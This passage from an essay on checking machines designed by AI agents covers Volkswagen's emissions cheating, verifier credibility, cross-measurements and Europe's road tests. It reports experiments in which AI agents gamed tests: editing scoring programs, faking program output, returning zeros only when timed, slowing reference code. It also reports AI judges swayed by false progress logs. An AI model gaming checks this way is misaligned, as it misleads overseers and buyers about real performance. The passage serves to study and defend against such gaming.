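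Liability also gives people a reason to hide evidence. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered. An agent's commands are easier to preserve, if the agent can't edit the log. Investigators could then check the agent's attempts for cheating, as Cole and colleagues did.

Volkswagen's deception also depended on many people, and some of them resisted. Engineers objected in 2006 and raised concerns again over the steering-wheel check, and an employee who ignored instructions was the first to admit the deception to regulators. A company that hands the whole design to one agent, or to several copies of the same model, may have nobody who would object or tell regulators. An agent could be trained to report such problems, but it would have to recognise them first. In the steering-wheel example, the search could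 produce a car that behaves differently during tests without any record of this in the agent's notes.

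## The case for physical tests as one part of a larger check

A road test would expose the car in that example, whatever the agent's notes contained, because the car pollutes in normal driving. People who want physical tests as part of a larger check build their case on examples like this. They accept that a physical test leaves things out, but value it because it makes gaming harder. How much harder depends on the rest of the testing. An agent seeking an undeserved score will use the easiest method left, so a perfect flow meter adds little if the agent can edit the file that stores the readings.

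### Cheap verdicts and credible ones

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares about 150 verifiers for robot controllers on two properties. Availability is how cheaply, how early and how often a verifier can give a verdict. Credibility is how reliably a high score indicates that the robot did its task.

| Source of the verdict | Availability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Slow and costly | Closest to what people intended, though people disagree |
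| A written rule or formal check | Cheap once the robot's state is known | Good if the rule and the measured state are right |
| A trained model | Cheap enough to score every frame of a video | Depends on how closely the case resembles its training data |
| The robot's own controller | Almost free | Describes the controller more than the outcome |

Wan and colleagues saw credibility fall as availability rose across the four groups, though they did not measure the relationship as a curve. Li and colleagues describe an experiment on a real robot arm that gives some idea of how much performance is lost when a model replaces a human judge. Training on a person's verdicts raised the arm's success at picking up and placing objects from 5% to 75%. Training on the verdicts of RoboReward, a model built for judging robots, raised it to 50%, and a more general Google model raised it only to 10%. Each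 figure comes from about 20 trials, so the order is more reliable than the exact gaps.

A physical test of a machine is usually near the slow, credible end of this range. It can still lose credibility if a weak judge reads the result.

The effect of a verifier's errors also depends on how its scores are used. The errors partly average out when engineers are choosing among designs that nobody tuned to the test. But if an agent is searching for high scores, one rare situation in which the score is wrong may be enough to spoil the result, because the search will tend to end up there. Every accuracy figure that Wan and colleagues collected came from cases without such a search. The experiment in which a robot arm learned to open the wrong drawer is one of the few in robotics that included one.

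Wan and colleagues propose a way to measure the damage, by scoring the same work with verifiers that the agent never trained against:

real share of the gain = gain on the outside verifiers / gain on the agent's own verifier

Suppose an agent's test bench shows a pump's efficiency rising from 70% to 80%, while another laboratory measures a rise from 70% to 76%. The real share of the measured gain is then 6/10, and the other four percentage points came from the agent's bench. This share will be too high if both laboratories have the same fault.

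### Seven measures and their gaps

Each of the following measures closes some ways to game a test and leaves others open.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, randomised conditions | Designs tuned to the published test | Rare conditions, and ones that nobody listed |
| Instruments and data outside the agent's reach | Altered readings and calculations | Faulty instruments, and designs that disturb them |
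| A second measurement on a different principle | One instrument that reads wrong | Errors that affect both measurements |
| Specimens from the production line | Hand-picked or reinforced prototypes | Weaknesses that every unit has |
| Teardown | Early wear, hidden parts, software that detects tests | Differences that nobody recognises as important |
| Tests by a hostile party | Tricks that the test's authors missed | Tricks that the hostile party also misses |
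| Monitoring in use | Slow failures, rare failures, untested conditions | Harm done before anyone acts |

Random conditions are good at finding common weaknesses. If a pump fails in one operating condition out of ten, ten hidden random conditions have a 65% chance of revealing the failure. If it fails in one out of a hundred, the chance is only about 10%. Hidden conditions are also the only way to measure the deployment gap.

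Hiding the scoring rules can also help. Li and colleagues describe a study in simulation with 16 robot tasks whose scoring rules didn't match their instructions. An agent that could read the rules scored 51.6%, and one that saw only whether it had passed scored 27.8%. The researchers then rescored the same attempts with rules that matched the instructions. The agent that had read the original rules scored 45.0% and the other scored 47.2%, so reading the rules had helped the agent satisfy them but hadn't made it better at the tasks.

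Keeping the agent away from the data also means keeping its commentary away from the judge. Li and colleagues report another experiment, in which AI judges watched clips of robots losing progress. The judges abandoned a correct verdict 10 to 35 percentage points more often when the researchers added a line of log text claiming progress than when they added a neutral line. A short warning that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect.

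Taking specimens from the production line matters even when nobody cheats. If pumps of one model vary in efficiency with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 20 will be about 1.9 points more efficient than the average pump that customers get. Sampling from the line doesn't help when only one copy of a machine exists, which is so far the case for many agent-designed machines.

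Teardown means taking a machine apart to see how it got its result. It can fail even when people look in the right place. Two of the small SUVs that did worse on the passenger's side looked the same on both sides once their bumper covers were removed. If software controls the machine, inspectors also have to examine the software. In 2016 the European Commission decided that authorities should supervise a car's emissions control strategy more closely before approving the car.

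A hostile tester's job is to make the test give a wrong answer. Li and colleagues describe a project in which AI agents built 25 robot simulations and another agent tried to break each one using only movements the robot was allowed to make. It found a real defect in about three-quarters of them.

### Checking the flow meter with a thermometer

The test pump's misleading flow meter shows how a second measurement works. The energy that a pump wastes on friction and turbulence turns into heat, and nearly all of that heat goes into the water:

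temperature rise = power lost / (mass of water per second × specific heat)

The specific heat of water is about 4,186 joules per kilogram per kelvin. The pump really moves 10 kg of water a second and loses 638 W, so the water should warm by

638 / (10 × 4,186) = 0.0152 K, or 15.2 millikelvin (mK).

If the meter that reads 3% high were right, the pump would be moving 10.3 kg a second. Its useful power would be 2,021 W and its loss 579 W, so the water should warm by

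579 / (10.3 × 4,186) = 0.0134 K, or 13.4 mK.

The temperature rise measured between the inlet and outlet would therefore differ by 1.8 mK from the rise calculated from the flow meter's reading. The calculation assumes that no heat escapes through the pump's casing and that the water enters and leaves at the same speed. It also ignores the slight warming from compressing the water, which at 20 °C adds about 3 mK to both figures and doesn't change the difference between them.

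With the same simplifications, the temperature rise gives the efficiency directly:

efficiency = (g × head) / (g × head + specific heat × temperature rise) = 196.2 / (196.2 + 63.8) = 75.5%

This formula uses neither the flow meter nor the shaft power measurement, so an error in either one would show up as a disagreement. But an error of 1 mK in the temperature rise changes the result by about 1.2 percentage points. The thermometers have to be accurate to about a millikelvin to detect a 3% flow error, and a thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree would be useless. The check is easier on high-pressure pumps, because a pump with the same efficiency and ten times the head would warm the water ten times as much.

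The thermometer readings could also be misleading. If the water is warmer than the room, some heat escapes through the casing, and every 42 W that escapes lowers the temperature rise by 1 mK. For both methods to give the same false figure of 77.7%, a pump would have to swirl the water by the right amount and also lose about 76 W through its casing. An agent is much less likely to find that combination by accident, and insulating the pump would prevent it.

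The laboratory should also decide in advance what to do if the two results disagree. Perkin-Elmer had second and third measurements of the Hubble mirror and dismissed both.

### Europe's road tests

Europe's Real Driving Emissions (RDE) rules for cars combine several of these measures. Testers drive a car on public roads with portable instruments connected to its exhaust. A trip takes 90 to 120 minutes and must include city, country and motorway driving, but it has no fixed sequence of speeds for software to recognise. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the Commission had been working on such tests since 2007, well before the Volkswagen scandal.

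From January 2016 the road tests only collected data, and from September 2017 new models had to pass them. The laboratory limit for a diesel car was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. ICCT (2016), from the council that sponsored the American road tests, reports that new models could at first emit up to 2.1 times that limit on the road, and that the multiple was due to fall to 1.5 by January 2020.

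Part of this allowance exists because portable instruments on a real road give more variable results than a fixed laboratory cycle, as EUbusiness explains. The allowance also lets carmakers emit more than the limit. As instruments improved, the Commission concluded that the margin could fall from 43% to 23%, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*. That would lower the maximum on-road emissions allowed for a diesel car from about 114 to 98 milligrams per kilometre.

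*Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) acknowledges that one road test before approval cannot cover all traffic and weather, and calls for tests of cars already in use. *Clean Mobility*, a set of answers from the European Commission, explains that authorities have had to check cars in use every year since January 2019. Independent groups can also have accredited laboratories run officially recognised tests, so a carmaker no longer knows who will test its cars or when. The same package of rules introduced fuel consumption meters for monitoring (ICCT, 2018).

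Roadside sensors provide a separate check on the results. They measure the exhaust of passing cars, and a camera reads the number plate to identify the model. DieselNet's *ICCT: Evaluation of real-world vehicle emissions in Brussels* gives the findings for diesel cars in one city. The last two figures in this table are calculated from its percentages.

| Diesel cars measured in Brussels | NOx as a multiple of the laboratory limit |
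|---|---|
| Euro 4, no road test | 3 |
| Euro 5, no road test | 4 |
| Euro 6, no road test | 5 |
| Euro 6d-TEMP, road test required | about 1.9 (63% lower than earlier Euro 6) |
| Euro 6d, road test required | about 1.3 (74% lower than earlier Euro 6) |

TU Dresden (2025) reached a similar conclusion from roadside measurements across Europe between 2013 and 2023, finding that the change to road tests brought diesel NOx into line with the limits. Tighter laboratory limits had not done this, and for a long time emissions from new diesel cars had risen. DieselNet's *EU: Cars and Light Trucks* credits the road test with forcing carmakers to fit more robust exhaust treatment. These are before-and-after comparisons, though, and regulators, courts and buyers were watching diesel cars more closely after 2015. The road tests probably caused much of the improvement, but the measurements can't separate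 the tests' effect from the scandal's.

The developers of one roadside system called it "difficult if not impossible to defeat" because it has no set driving cycle, according to Auto Express' *New “impossible to cheat” emissions rating system launches*. That seems reasonable for a whole model of car. But each reading captures only a moment of driving, so researchers need many passing cars to judge one model, and by then customers have already bought them.

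Road tests can also leave gaps. DieselNet's *ICCT study analyzes real world NOx performance of Euro VI-D trucks* reports that trucks emitted about four times as much NOx per unit of engine work in the urban part of their official road tests as over the whole trip. Urban emissions averaged 1.5 times the limit for the trip. The whole-trip average was therefore less than half the limit, and a truck could pass while polluting heavily in cities, where the most people breathe its exhaust. The tests also covered cold starts and slow driving poorly. A limit on the average gives engineers little reason to improve the worst part, so this can happen without anyone cheating.

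### Locked and hardened software tests

Controlled experiments on these measures come mostly from software. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks with the scoring program in the agent's own workspace. Agents told only to improve the score edited that program in half of their runs. Locking the evaluator, which means scoring with a clean copy that the agent cannot reach, reduced successful tampering to zero, and the runs took about 25 to 31% longer.

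Any change to the scoring program counted as an attempt, so the one-half figure may include clumsy edits as well as deliberate ones. The two models were also small and old; the larger was Qwen1.5-7B. A scripted attack in the same study is more informative about test design. It failed only when the researchers protected both the evaluator and the test answers. When they locked the evaluator but left the answers readable, the attack used the answers every time, and when they protected only the answers, it altered the evaluator every time.

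Many software tests have weaknesses that their writers missed. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to cheat on 1,968 agent tasks without seeing the tests' code, and the models succeeded on 323 (16%). One task was to configure a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The models found three ways to pass without doing so, including a fake program that printed the three resolutions. A later paper by an overlapping team, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports that 22% of 1,860 tasks were hackable.

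Zhong and colleagues then automated the repairs. One model attacks a test, another changes the test to block the attack, and a third attempts the task honestly to check that the test still accepts real solutions. Because the attacking model can read the test's code, it can find weaknesses that a stronger model without the code would have to guess. Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly small model, hardened the tests. On one task from KernelBench, a set of tasks about speeding up programs for graphics chips, this cut the success rate of attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76% to zero. On 77 varied tasks from Terminal Bench, it cut the rate from 39% to 17%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%.

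Zeng and colleagues improved the method by running every test in a separate workspace and checking each repair against known good solutions. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 without access to the test's code fell from 70% to 12%, while the success rate of honest attempts barely changed. The hardening cost an average of $1.45 per task. Much of the protection depended on keeping the test secret, since attackers who could read the hardened test succeeded in 40 to 63% of attempts, depending on the model.

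### Why a test rig is harder to harden

KernelBench is the closest of these to a physical test, because the verifier has to run the submitted program to time it, just as a bench has to run the pump. In one case Zeng and colleagues describe, the program gave correct answers when the verifier checked them but returned zeros when the verifier timed it, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently on the rollers. The first repair checked the answers during timing too. The attacking model then calculated the answer once and reused it, because the inputs never changed, so the next repair supplied new inputs for every run. Across 53 KernelBench tasks, attackers who could read the hardened verifier still succeeded in 44 to 81% of attempts.

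An agent can also game any score that is a ratio by distorting either of the two measurements in it. KernelBench divides the time of a reference program by the time of the submitted one. Zhong and colleagues found that an attacking model had slowed the reference program instead of speeding up its own, for a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Pump efficiency is also a ratio, so an agent can raise it by making the shaft power read low or the flow read high.

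Hardening a bench this way would be slow and expensive. Zeng and colleagues allowed up to 45 attacks per task, in 15 rounds of three. Suppose each attack on a pump bench needs a new $500 pump and two days of work. All 45 would cost $22,500 and take 90 days, before anyone tested a repair. It would also be harder than with software to tell whether an attack had worked. People can see from a log that a program returned zeros, but they can recognise a false efficiency reading only if they know the pump's true efficiency from another source.

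On the other hand, a physical test bench probably has fewer weaknesses than a software test. Many of the software attacks replaced a system program with a fake one, and a pump being tested can't replace the flow meter. Nobody seems to have published a similar audit of physical test benches, so there is no figure to compare with the 16% for software.

Some of the attacks could run in a simulation of the bench. The Georgia agent found the mistake in its own test plan that way, without using up any boards. But a simulated attack can use only what the simulation contains, so simulation would miss attacks that rely on something like the soldering iron.

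### Cost, delay and adaptation

Every added check costs money and rejects some good designs. If seven independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of good designs, together they reject about 30%. Few projects can afford to run every check on every design, but they can save the expensive ones for the most promising designs. Suppose a simulation costs $1, a bench test $1,000 and a full examination by an outside laboratory $10,000. Putting 1,000 designs through all three would cost $11 million. Simulating all 1,000, bench-testing the best 20 and sending two of those to the laboratory would cost $41,000. Using the laboratory less often also gives the agent less chance to adapt to it.

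This saving depends on how well the first stage predicts the results of physical tests. Li and colleagues describe a project that rebuilt real robot tasks in simulation and developed programs there. The programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. That is close enough for a first selection but not for a final verdict. Physical trials can also take little time or labor when the equipment survives them. One automated robot station ran about 850 trials in 24 hours, less than two minutes each, and needed human help three times.

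Testing is slower when somebody has to make the machine first, as the teams in MIT's JARVIS Challenge found. An agent can revise a drawing in minutes and then wait weeks for a part. This delay creates pressure to skip the later checks, particularly for a company whose competitors skip them. Simpler parts and standard kits, as in RoboBuilder, reduce the delay but restrict what the agent can design. Monitoring machines in use is slower still and can't protect the first customers.

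More money doesn't answer the objection that search adapts to each new rule. Zeng and colleagues' results show this in software. After they had moved the Terminal Bench tests to a separate workspace, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 96% of attacks when it could read the test. Two rounds of repairs reduced this to 77%, ten rounds to 67% and fifteen to 63%. The later rounds helped less, and nothing suggests that the rate was heading for zero.

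A judge can also start to miss a larger share of failures even when nothing is being optimized to pass it. Li and colleagues report a simulated placing task in which researchers improved a robot's program from 67% to 97% success, using the simulator's own record of what had happened. Before the improvement, an AI judge wrongly accepted 31% of the failures in which the object was left hovering. Afterward, it accepted 50% of such failures, because the remaining ones were harder to see. There were far fewer of them, so the robot was still much better overall.

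Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a remaining failure can do. A diesel car that emits 1.3 times the limit does much less damage than one that emits five times the limit, and regulators can tighten the rules again. A partial improvement is worth far less for a machine like the imagined fusion generator, because one overlooked use could kill a great many people before anyone could write the next rule.
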